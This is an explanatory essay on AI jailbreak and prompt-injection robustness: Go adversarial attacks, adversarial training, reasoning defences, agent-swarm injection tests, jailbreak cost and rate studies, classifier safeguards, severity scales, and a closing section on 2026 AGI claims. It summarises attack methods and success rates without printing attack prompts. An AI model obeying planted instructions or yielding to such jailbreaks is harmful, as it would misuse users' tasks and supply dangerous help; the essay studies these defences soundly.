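| Different neural network | The original opponent won only 2.5% of games | 78% against very deep search |

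The opponent that won 81% of games against the nine-round defence needed less than 5% of the computing used for the program it beat. Most of the successful attacks still used a ring, but changed its size, its position or the arrangement of stones inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo did not carry over what it had learned from one to the next, so the same type of failure still occurred after a particular attack stopped working.

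The defences did make attacks harder. When the program from the nine-round defence examined 4,096 positions per move instead of 512, the opponent's win rate fell from 81% to 4%. The original ring attack had remained much more effective against deeper search. Tseng and colleagues also found that stopping any fixed attack took little computing. During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. They suggest that a defence might eventually succeed if researchers could find varied attacks much faster.

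### How far Go resembles language

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be easier to defend than language. A player has a limited number of legal moves, whereas a chatbot user can type anything. Playing well and being hard to exploit do not conflict in Go, but a chatbot that refuses more attacks will often refuse more harmless requests. KataGo also plays far above human level on average, yet after several rounds of repair it remained vulnerable to a trick that amateurs can learn to avoid. There is therefore little reason to expect greater ability alone to protect a chatbot.

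Other differences favour language models. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it may seldom have met strategies it would not choose itself. Tseng and colleagues consider this kind of training a likely cause of the weakness, since changing the neural network did not help. Language models learn from text by millions of people with very different aims. A chatbot can also decline a suspicious request or pass it to a person, but a Go program has to play on. And the attackers could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo for as long as they liked, whereas a company can update a chatbot or close an attacker's account.

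The Go results are therefore good evidence that blocking known attacks can fail to stop close variants, even in a very capable system. But win rates in Go don't indicate how often attacks on a chatbot succeed.

### A known jailbreak that still worked

KataGo's developers had at least defended it against the known attack. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) describe a case where the developers had not done even that. In May 2026, their organisation, the research non-profit FAR.AI, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The model refused every plain request for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

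A jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on the later model 100% of the time and took an attacker about 15 minutes to use. Two other attacks took 45 minutes and two and a half hours, and each worked 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming, so its answers were not just superficial compliance.

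In this case, the same input still produced harmful answers in a newer model. DeepSeek probably did not train the new model against the old jailbreak, though it may have tried and failed. The result is weak evidence of how hard language models are to defend, because one fixed attack is relatively easy to stop. DeepSeek could still block this text in its own online service, but it can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

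### What adversarial training and size can do

A defence that attackers can eventually break may still be worth having if it makes them work harder. The main way to do this by training is *adversarial training*, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to respond correctly. Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss $\mathcal L$ on inputs $x$ with correct answers $y$. Adversarial training lowers the loss after an attacker has made the worst change $t$ from some permitted set $T$:

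$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{t\in T}\,\mathcal L\big(f(t(x)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Nobody can list everything that belongs in $T$ for language, so a developer has to choose some kinds of attack to defend against and hope that the protection extends to others.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how well this works in models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the text to make the model give the wrong label.

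Increasing a model's size alone did not reliably protect it. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest in the same family. On spam, however, a model with over 50 times as many weights as another was easier to fool. Adversarial training helped consistently. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 of the new attacks to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and normal examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

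They also compared what each side has to spend. Let $D$ be the computing spent on adversarial training and $K$ the computing an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. For a model of a given size, the results roughly follow

$$K \propto D^{\beta}, \qquad \text{with } \beta < 1.$$

If $\beta$ were 0.5, for example, the developer would have to quadruple $D$ to double the resources an attacker needs. At every model size studied, the attacker gained when both sides doubled their resources, but larger models started from a better position. If the trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more resources than defending it, though this is a long extrapolation from small models sorting emails.

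The protection also had limits similar to those in the Go results. The researchers trained models against strings added at the end of a text. After this training, larger models resisted strings inserted 90% of the way through the text better than smaller models did, but no model reliably resisted strings placed at the beginning.

Attackers can also choose whichever method needs the least computing. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the open model Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights. From the smaller model to the larger, the computing needed to jailbreak half the requests rose 20-fold for a gradient-based attack, but only 2.8-fold for one using ready-made templates. An attacker who can use either will choose the templates, so the smaller increase matters more.

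### What longer reasoning can do

A model that reasons before answering can use that reasoning to notice that an instruction doesn't come from its user. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. In one test, the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions. When the models reasoned for long enough, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings.

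Forty people tried to jailbreak o1-preview at five reasoning settings, without knowing how much reasoning it was doing. They still succeeded at the highest setting, but needed an average of 22.6 attempts per success, compared with 11.0 at the lowest. They needed about 16 at each of the three settings in between, so the improvement was not steady.

More reasoning did not clearly help when an automatic attacker reworded harmful requests. The attacker could remove the obvious bad intent and ask for information that also has innocent uses, which often left it unclear whether the model should refuse. More reasoning can't settle what an unclear rule requires, though it can help a model apply a clear one. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found a similar split in open models, where longer reasoning generally improved resistance to prompt injection but made little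 difference to how they handled harmful requests. Attackers may also try to cut the reasoning short. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this, although a developer could watch for unusually brief reasoning.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, argue that reasoning helps most when a model already has some resistance to attack. On one set of altered images, the largest amount of reasoning lowered the attack's success rate against an o1 model only from 46% to 39%. The researchers suspected that a model can't follow a safety instruction on an input it can't interpret properly. They told three image-reading models to ignore any text in a picture, then altered the picture to make them obey that text. The instruction gave no protection to a model without adversarial training, but it made the attack much harder on the model with the most such training. Training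 and reasoning may work better together than separately.

### Current models against stronger attackers

The most recent evidence shows both attacks and defences improving. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed sets of prompt injections stopped working on leading models around mid-2025. By autumn 2026, attacks people had written for a public competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

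The Google DeepMind team therefore built a stronger attacker. Sixteen copies of a language model work in eight pairs, share notes and can see one another's best attempts. Each of 100 scenarios pairs an ordinary task for the target model with an unrelated action that the injection should trigger. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make the model record someone's blood pressure and heart rate. The attackers get up to 320 queries per scenario and succeed if any one of them works.

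| Target model | Resisted 150 queries from Gemini 3.6 Flash | Resisted 150 queries from Gemini 4 Argon | Resisted all 320 queries from Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

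Gemini 4 Argon resisted far more attacks than the older Gemini models, even against the strongest attacker. General ability doesn't explain all of this improvement, because the three open-weight models in the last rows perform well on other tests but resisted almost no attacks.

The attackers also broke a larger share of the remaining scenarios in later queries than in earlier ones. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the first 150 queries broke 13 of the 100 scenarios, and the remaining 170 broke 21 of the other 87. The share also rose for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Independent attempts usually succeed less often once the easy scenarios are broken, so the increase is consistent with attackers learning as they go, though the second set of queries is slightly larger and the numbers are small.

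Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model, so the commercial product should do better than these figures. They also deliberately chose mostly harmless actions, to test whether a model ignores planted instructions even when they don't look dangerous. A model might be more suspicious of an instruction to send away someone's passwords. But the results for Gemini 4 Argon show how much a robustness score depends on the attacker. If the team had used only Gemini 3.8 Flash and weaker Gemini models as attackers and stopped after 150 queries, Gemini 4 Argon would have had a perfect score.

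## What can be claimed about safeguards that are sometimes broken

A developer who says that a model is safe against jailbreaks might mean that no attack works, that attacks succeed at less than a stated rate, or that a successful attack takes more than a stated amount of effort or money. Each of these claims about a model's *safeguards* (its training, filters, account monitoring and anything else that prevents harmful outputs) needs different evidence.

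### Three claims and the evidence for them

One success refutes the claim that no attack works, and no amount of testing can establish it.

A claim about how often a safeguard fails has to specify what it counts. Suppose 100 people each send a model 50 harmful messages, and one of them gets ten harmful answers. The attack success rate is 0.2% per message but 1% per person. The claim also needs a stated set of attacks and a standard for what counts as a harmful answer. A large enough random sample can then support or refute the claim, but only for that set of attacks.

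If a safeguard is claimed to take a certain amount of effort to break, a single success with less effort refutes the claim. To support the claim, skilled attackers have to spend more than that amount and fail, preferably with several methods, because the claim must hold for the easiest one. Finding an attack can also take far more effort than repeating it. The jailbreak that FAR.AI reused against DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have taken its inventor days, but FAR.AI needed 15 minutes because someone had already shared it.

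### What it costs to find a jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated this cost for four leading models in July 2026. The FAR.AI team combined 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, into attacks. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. The team tried them on harmful requests about five kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A combination counted as a *universal jailbreak* if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests about one kind of threat.

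| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which calls the results a floor and not a clean bill of health. It overstates the result for Grok 4.5 when it says that $58 was enough to get harmful information about every kind of threat tested. The technical report counts jailbreaks that work for only one kind of threat, and even the expert's 500 combinations included no universal jailbreak for biological requests to that model.

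The low prices show that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were not expensive to break, at least for someone who already had FAR.AI's toolkit. The estimates leave out the work of building the toolkit. The test also checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were accurate, so it doesn't show how much the answers would have helped a criminal.

The $14,000 figure is a much weaker result because it applies only to random search through these combinations. The test excluded attacks that adjust to the model's replies, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Random search could also have missed jailbreaks among these combinations. It found none in 1,000 tries, but by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of combinations could still work. The 67 techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 could be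 universal jailbreaks.

The automatic grader may also have missed some jailbreaks. When Timm and colleagues compared it with human labels on 600 answers, it missed 23.6% of the successful attacks. If it missed them evenly across requests, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would have scored about 69%, below the 75% bar. This hardly affects the ranking, since the same grader marked every model, but it makes "none found" less reassuring.

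In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave describes a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's test. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models before release for many developers and therefore has working relationships in the industry it ranks. FAR.AI also has an interest in promoting the safety standard it published with the leaderboard.

### The chance of a break in one attempt

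Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures a rate instead of a price. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models for prizes, and it draws on these for the attacks in its tests. In November 2026 it published the chance that one attempt to get help with a chemical or biological weapon would succeed:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
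|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These are low rates for attacks that skilled people designed to work, but attackers can try again. If each attempt to get chemical information from GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4% chance, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.014)^{50} \approx 51\%.$$

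For Gemini 4 Neon, the same calculation gives 95%.

Real attempts aren't independent. One reason is that attackers differ in skill and requests differ in difficulty, which makes the true figure lower. If the success rate $p$ varies from attacker to attacker with an average of $\bar p$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-p)^n\big] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^n.$$

Competition figures on Gray Swan's tracker suggest that the variation is large. Of 4,508 participants, only 1,179, or 26%, ever broke a model, although together they made 5.7 million attempts and achieved 157,308 breaks. Suppose that only 26% of attackers could ever succeed against GPT-6.2 Astra. To produce an average of 1.4%, those attackers would need a success rate of 5.4% per attempt. After 50 attempts, 94% of them would have succeeded, but that is only 24% of all attackers, less than half of the 51% above. (The real participants made different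 numbers of attempts, so this only illustrates the size of the effect.)

Learning has the opposite effect. If an attacker's chance of success starts at 1.4% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each attempt, the chance of succeeding within 50 attempts is about 86%. Google DeepMind's attacking agents seem to have learned in this way against Gemini 4 Argon. Successful attackers can also share what they found, which may make the next person's first attempt almost certain to work.

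A developer can lower an attacker's overall chance of success by closing the account before they have made many attempts. We therefore can't work out how likely a determined person is to succeed from the per-attempt success rate alone. We also need to know how much attackers vary, how fast they learn and how soon somebody stops them.

The length of each conversation matters too. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, found that models rank differently when attackers can send several messages than when they can send only one. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells security products, but their point does not depend on how dangerous either kind of attack is.

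### When a newer model is easier to break

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports a case in which robustness apparently got worse from one release to the next. The study used an automated attack tool developed by the security laboratory that Franco heads at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Another language model wrote the attacks, which covered 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from fraud to copyright infringement. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, judged the answer harmful.

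The study first compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Fable 5, and a later revision added Fable 5.1. Two of the attack methods ran in full against all three models. One adapts to the model's replies, and the other makes a single attempt without feedback.

| Share of requests that produced a confirmed harmful answer | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods combined | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
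| Adaptive method | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Single-try method | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive method, counting only requests the model replied to | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Single-try method, counting only requests the model replied to | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The last two rows matter because Fable 5 gave empty replies to 44% of the attacks, and an empty reply can't be harmful. Much of Fable 5's advantage against the adaptive method came from these empty replies, but its advantage over Fable 5.1 against the single-try method remains when we leave them out.

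The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 has a serious confound because the second round used a newer model to write the attacks, which may have made them better. Franco argues that a better attacker should have improved both methods about equally, whereas the gap was very large for one and, among requests that drew a reply, "exactly zero" for the other. But the study's own figures for the second comparison are 9.7% and 12.1%, so the gap is not zero. The argument still has some force because the two gaps differ so much in size. Rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question, but nobody has done this yet.

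Robustness fell in some categories but improved in others. On requests concerning child safety, the adaptive method succeeded 10.2% of the time against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Fable 5.1. FAR.AI found a similarly mixed change between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. The number of universal jailbreaks for biological requests in the expert's set fell from ten to zero, while the numbers for the other four kinds of threat stayed similar or rose. A developer can therefore make a model more robust in one category and less robust in another, much as other kinds of post-training have side effects.

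Franco's data also show how far attempts can be from independent. In an analysis of the adaptive method against Fable 5, 247 of 477 successes came in the first of up to three rounds. If every round had had the same independent chance of success, there would have been about 718 successes in total. The easy requests succeeded early, and most of the others kept failing.

The study concludes that even the best models are "reliably breakable" under sustained automated attack. That is true for an attacker who would accept a harmful answer to any of 7,826 requests, but one who wanted a particular answer from Fable 5 would usually have failed.

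Fable 5 gave hundreds of harmful answers in Franco's study, while FAR.AI's study found no universal jailbreaks for it. These results are consistent because FAR.AI looked for attacks that work on most requests about a few very dangerous subjects, where developers concentrate their safeguards, while Franco counted single successes on a much wider range of subjects. On cybersecurity, which both studies covered, Fable 5's combined rate in Franco's study was only 0.28%.

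### Screening requests and answers with separate classifiers

Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards in their test came from more than a year of work on layered defences. An important layer is a *classifier*, a separate model used to detect harmful text. Anthropic introduced one such system with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Its developers write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. A language model uses the list to generate many examples of both, including disguised and translated ones, and the developers train two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the main model produces it and can stop it partway through. If a new danger appears, the developers can add it to the constitution, generate new examples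 and retrain the classifiers without retraining the main model.

In an automated test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration system. Four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Their success refuted the claim that no attack works, even though the classifiers had stopped most of the attacks in the automated test.

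*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents the successor, which judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. To save compute, a lightweight first check, based partly on the main model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. If the first check uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the stronger classifier uses 100, and 5% of exchanges reach it, the average is $1+0.05\times100=6$ units, compared with 100 for running the stronger classifier on everything. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the first check because the stronger classifier decides what to block.

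The new system used a fortieth of the computing of a single-stage version that judged every exchange in full, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Human testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 1,700 hours. These are the developer's own results, and the hours measure only the effort of the people who took part.

Even very low false refusal rates affect many people, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous and the classifiers catch 95% of those. In ten million requests, the classifiers would stop 95 of the 100 dangerous ones. They would also block 38,000 harmless requests at a false refusal rate of 0.38%, or about 5,000 at 0.05%.

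Adding layers of safeguards helps less when the same attacks can get past all of them. If each of three layers independently lets through 10% of attacks, only 0.1% get past all three, but the rate stays at 10% if every attack that gets past the first layer also gets past the others. Using different kinds of evidence, such as text in one layer and the model's internal activity in another, should reduce this overlap.

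Attackers have adapted to classifiers as well. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. But the search set off many alarms before it succeeded, so a company that examines patterns across many requests, as well as judging each one separately, would have a good chance of noticing it.

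### How developers decide that safeguards are sufficient

As of December 2025, twelve developers had published policies for managing severe risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading developers, describes the usual procedure in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The developer first identifies ways a model could enable serious harm, then sets a *capability threshold* for each, such as being able to give substantial help with a major cyberattack. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold and could enable serious harm without further safeguards, the developer adds those safeguards before release.

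These thresholds concern what the model can do, and they determine when a developer needs stronger safeguards but not how often those safeguards may fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit as unfinished work that needs public discussion. Its companion, *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), covers classifiers and user monitoring, including their known limitations.

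Outside reviewers have criticised this vagueness. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that some policies lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. It gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve policies against 65 criteria to see what they commit each company to do. These commitments matter more as new laws begin to rely on the policies to hold companies to account.

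Anthropic's account of its cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 illustrates the decision. Anthropic divides requests into four categories. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as developing ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals also do, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. It aims to allow many lower-risk requests and all clearly harmless ones, such as fixing known faults in code. But it sets the classifiers to block anything that does not look very clearly safe. With this "safety margin", the classifiers catch more dangerous requests and also block some legitimate ones. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The account doesn't give an acceptable break rate.

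A developer's judgement about its safeguards may not be final. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government banned non-US citizens from using it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic could not separate users by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had addressed the jailbreak, and the model returned the next day. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, so its result applies to the repaired model.

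FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard. It would require developers to use the best available safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered combination of common techniques reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model can meet this standard without a perfect record, and a test can show that a model fails it. FAR.AI acknowledges that passing does not show that a model is secure.

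Any such standard also needs a limit on false refusals, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold under common attacks. The index also gives models credit for answering harmless requests.

### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

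A break rate gives equal weight to an answer that repeats an encyclopedia and one that explains a new way to attack a power grid. To separate such cases, Anthropic drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each step up is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
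- *Breadth* is how many different attacks or targets the same jailbreak works for.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak.

A jailbreak that provides no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

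Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw just before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

Measuring capability gain against existing tools is reasonable, but it could make each developer's failures look less serious because of other developers' failures, even as the total danger grew. If one company's model is easy to break, attackers can already get some information from it, so a jailbreak that extracts the same information from a better-defended model may score lower.

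In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry-wide scheme for grading jailbreaks. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it grades a jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four scores. The scheme is based on CVSS, the system security teams use to rate software flaws. Gleave says that developers dispute the severity of jailbreaks reported to them and decide alone when to fix them. A shared scale could help with this problem, though it would help less if developers also did all the grading.

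### Whether to accept a rate above zero

The most practical argument for tolerating some successful attacks is that the alternatives are worse. Refusing more requests can lower the rate of successful attacks, but it harms the people the safeguards are supposed to protect. For example, if a model refuses to help a security engineer find a flaw, an attacker may find it first.

Many harmful projects also need more than one answer. Suppose a plan requires ten answers, and each attempt to get one succeeds 1.4% of the time. The attacker will need about 714 attempts on average. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting the account closed, the chance of making 714 attempts without losing the account is less than 0.1%. An attacker could, however, spread the attempts over many accounts or companies. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because it might produce all ten answers in ten or a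 dozen attempts. This is a good reason for developers to care more about universal jailbreaks than about isolated breaks.

The case against relying on safeguards that are sometimes broken is that the worst outcomes could be so large. Leading developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. If people made 100,000 serious attempts a year to get help with a weapon and 1.4% succeeded, they would get 1,400 harmful answers. For most products, a company can observe failures and then improve, but that approach is unacceptable if a single failure could kill thousands of people.

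Attackers can also choose among models. FAR.AI argues that security therefore depends greatly on the least secure of the leading models available, so a very low failure rate at one company may mostly send attackers elsewhere. This favors a minimum standard for all developers over demanding perfection from any one of them. Open-weight models are the hardest to cover because their developers can't control downloaded copies.

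The acceptable rate should therefore depend on what a successful attack would provide. A developer can reasonably tolerate occasional breaks when the answer is offensive or easy to find with a search engine. For expert help with a mass-casualty weapon, a rate of 1% or 2% per attempt is hard to defend unless other measures make it very unlikely that anyone could use the result. If a developer can't show that, it can limit who has access to the capability. Anthropic does this for riskier cybersecurity work. Fable 5 is meant to block such work for everyone until there are better ways to identify legitimate users. Selected trusted organisations can use Claude Mythos, the version without those safeguards.

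## What persistent failures show about claims of general intelligence

Claims that a model is generally intelligent are seldom as definite as claims about safeguards, which can include a rate or a cost that later attacks may contradict. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means an AI system at least as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks. In 2026 several prominent people announced that AGI had arrived, and critics responded by pointing to things that models still get wrong. Whether those failures refute the claim depends on what exactly those people claimed and on how the failures were found.

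### The claims of 2026

The most carefully argued claim of general intelligence came in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February commentary in *Nature* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). Its four authors, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They accept that any exact boundary would be arbitrary but think there are clear cases on each side: people have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it despite being superhuman at arithmetic.

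Chen and colleagues ask how much evidence we need before crediting a person with general intelligence. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires expert work, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues conclude that leading models had already reached the first two tiers, and that we don't require more than this to consider a person generally intelligent.

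OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He was more direct in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026): "For me personally, I do think we're there."

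A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI trained the model on Nvidia chips, more than 100,000 of them according to Revell (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. It was Huang's second such announcement that year. The first had cited the popularity of AI agents, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out.

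AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither executive had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Without these, their claims can't be refuted or confirmed. The society adds that one system's achievements don't automatically count as another's. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the company's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and GPT-6 Astra only formalised and checked the proof.

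### The objection from failures

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answered the *Nature* commentary in the same journal and published a longer version as *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. By that definition, high benchmark scores can't establish AGI, because developers can train models for the benchmarks. They cite research on medical models that did well in tests but became unstable when the data changed slightly. In their view, current systems are brittle, sensitive to wording and inconsistent outside curated tests. They consider these weaknesses central, because the word "general" was supposed to exclude them.

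Part of their case may no longer hold. They discounted AI proofs of open mathematical problems partly because some of those problems were merely obscure, which is not true of Navier–Stokes. But their main complaint is about dependability, and even a correct proof of a famous result would not answer it.

Some critics of the GPT-6 Astra claim made similar points. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the *Nature* reply, called the model impressive but said the key question was how robust its new abilities were. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, doubted that the model had matched all human cognitive abilities. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" on which it failed.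 Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected instead that AGI has no definition stable enough for anyone to judge whether a model has reached it.

### People err too, and the bar moves

Chen and colleagues reply that general intelligence can't require perfection, since no person is perfect. People have false memories and biases, and they often assert falsehoods confidently. In Humanity's First Exam, people got about 9% of the original questions wrong. Critics who forget this compare machines with an idealized person. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias *anthropofabulation*, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies the idea to neural networks.

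In the 2023 Noema essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the time were already general. They compared these models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than any modern computer, but it was general-purpose because it could run many kinds of program.

Chen and colleagues also complain about sceptics who respond to each success by predicting failure just beyond it. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that researchers did once redraw the boundary between people and machines after every advance, such as a program that won at chess. But the standard has also fallen. Musser says that AI companies now want to erase the distinction, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse others of weakening the definition of AGI until it means good benchmark scores or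 economically useful work.

Asking a new question is different from raising the standard. After ChatGPT learned to count the r's in "strawberry", a user tried "cranberry", which was no harder, to check whether the repair extended beyond one word. Demanding a revolutionary scientific discovery does raise the standard, because we ask that of almost no one. Writing down the tasks in advance helps prevent people from either changing the questions or raising the standard later. In 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, listed ten varied tasks and said that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality.

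### Four things a claim might assert

Suppose someone says that a model has reached human level at a task. Let $s$ be the chance that the model succeeds on one attempt, and $h$ the chance that a typical person does. The speaker could mean any of the following.

| Claim | Condition | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task | $s$ is well above the rate for guessing | Failure on nearly every attempt, under every fair way of asking |
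| It does the task as well as a typical person | $s \ge h$ | More errors than people make on the same random sample of questions |
| It does the task dependably | $s \ge 1-\varepsilon$, for a stated $\varepsilon$ | An error rate above $\varepsilon$ on a random sample |
| It never fails | $s=1$ on every input | One failure |

A single wrong answer refutes only the last claim, which nobody in this debate makes.

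The first claim is easy to satisfy if we count any success. If a question has five plausible answers, someone who guesses blindly 16 times will be right at least once 97% of the time, since $1-0.8^{16}\approx0.97$. A model must therefore do better than guessing, which one correct answer in many attempts doesn't show.

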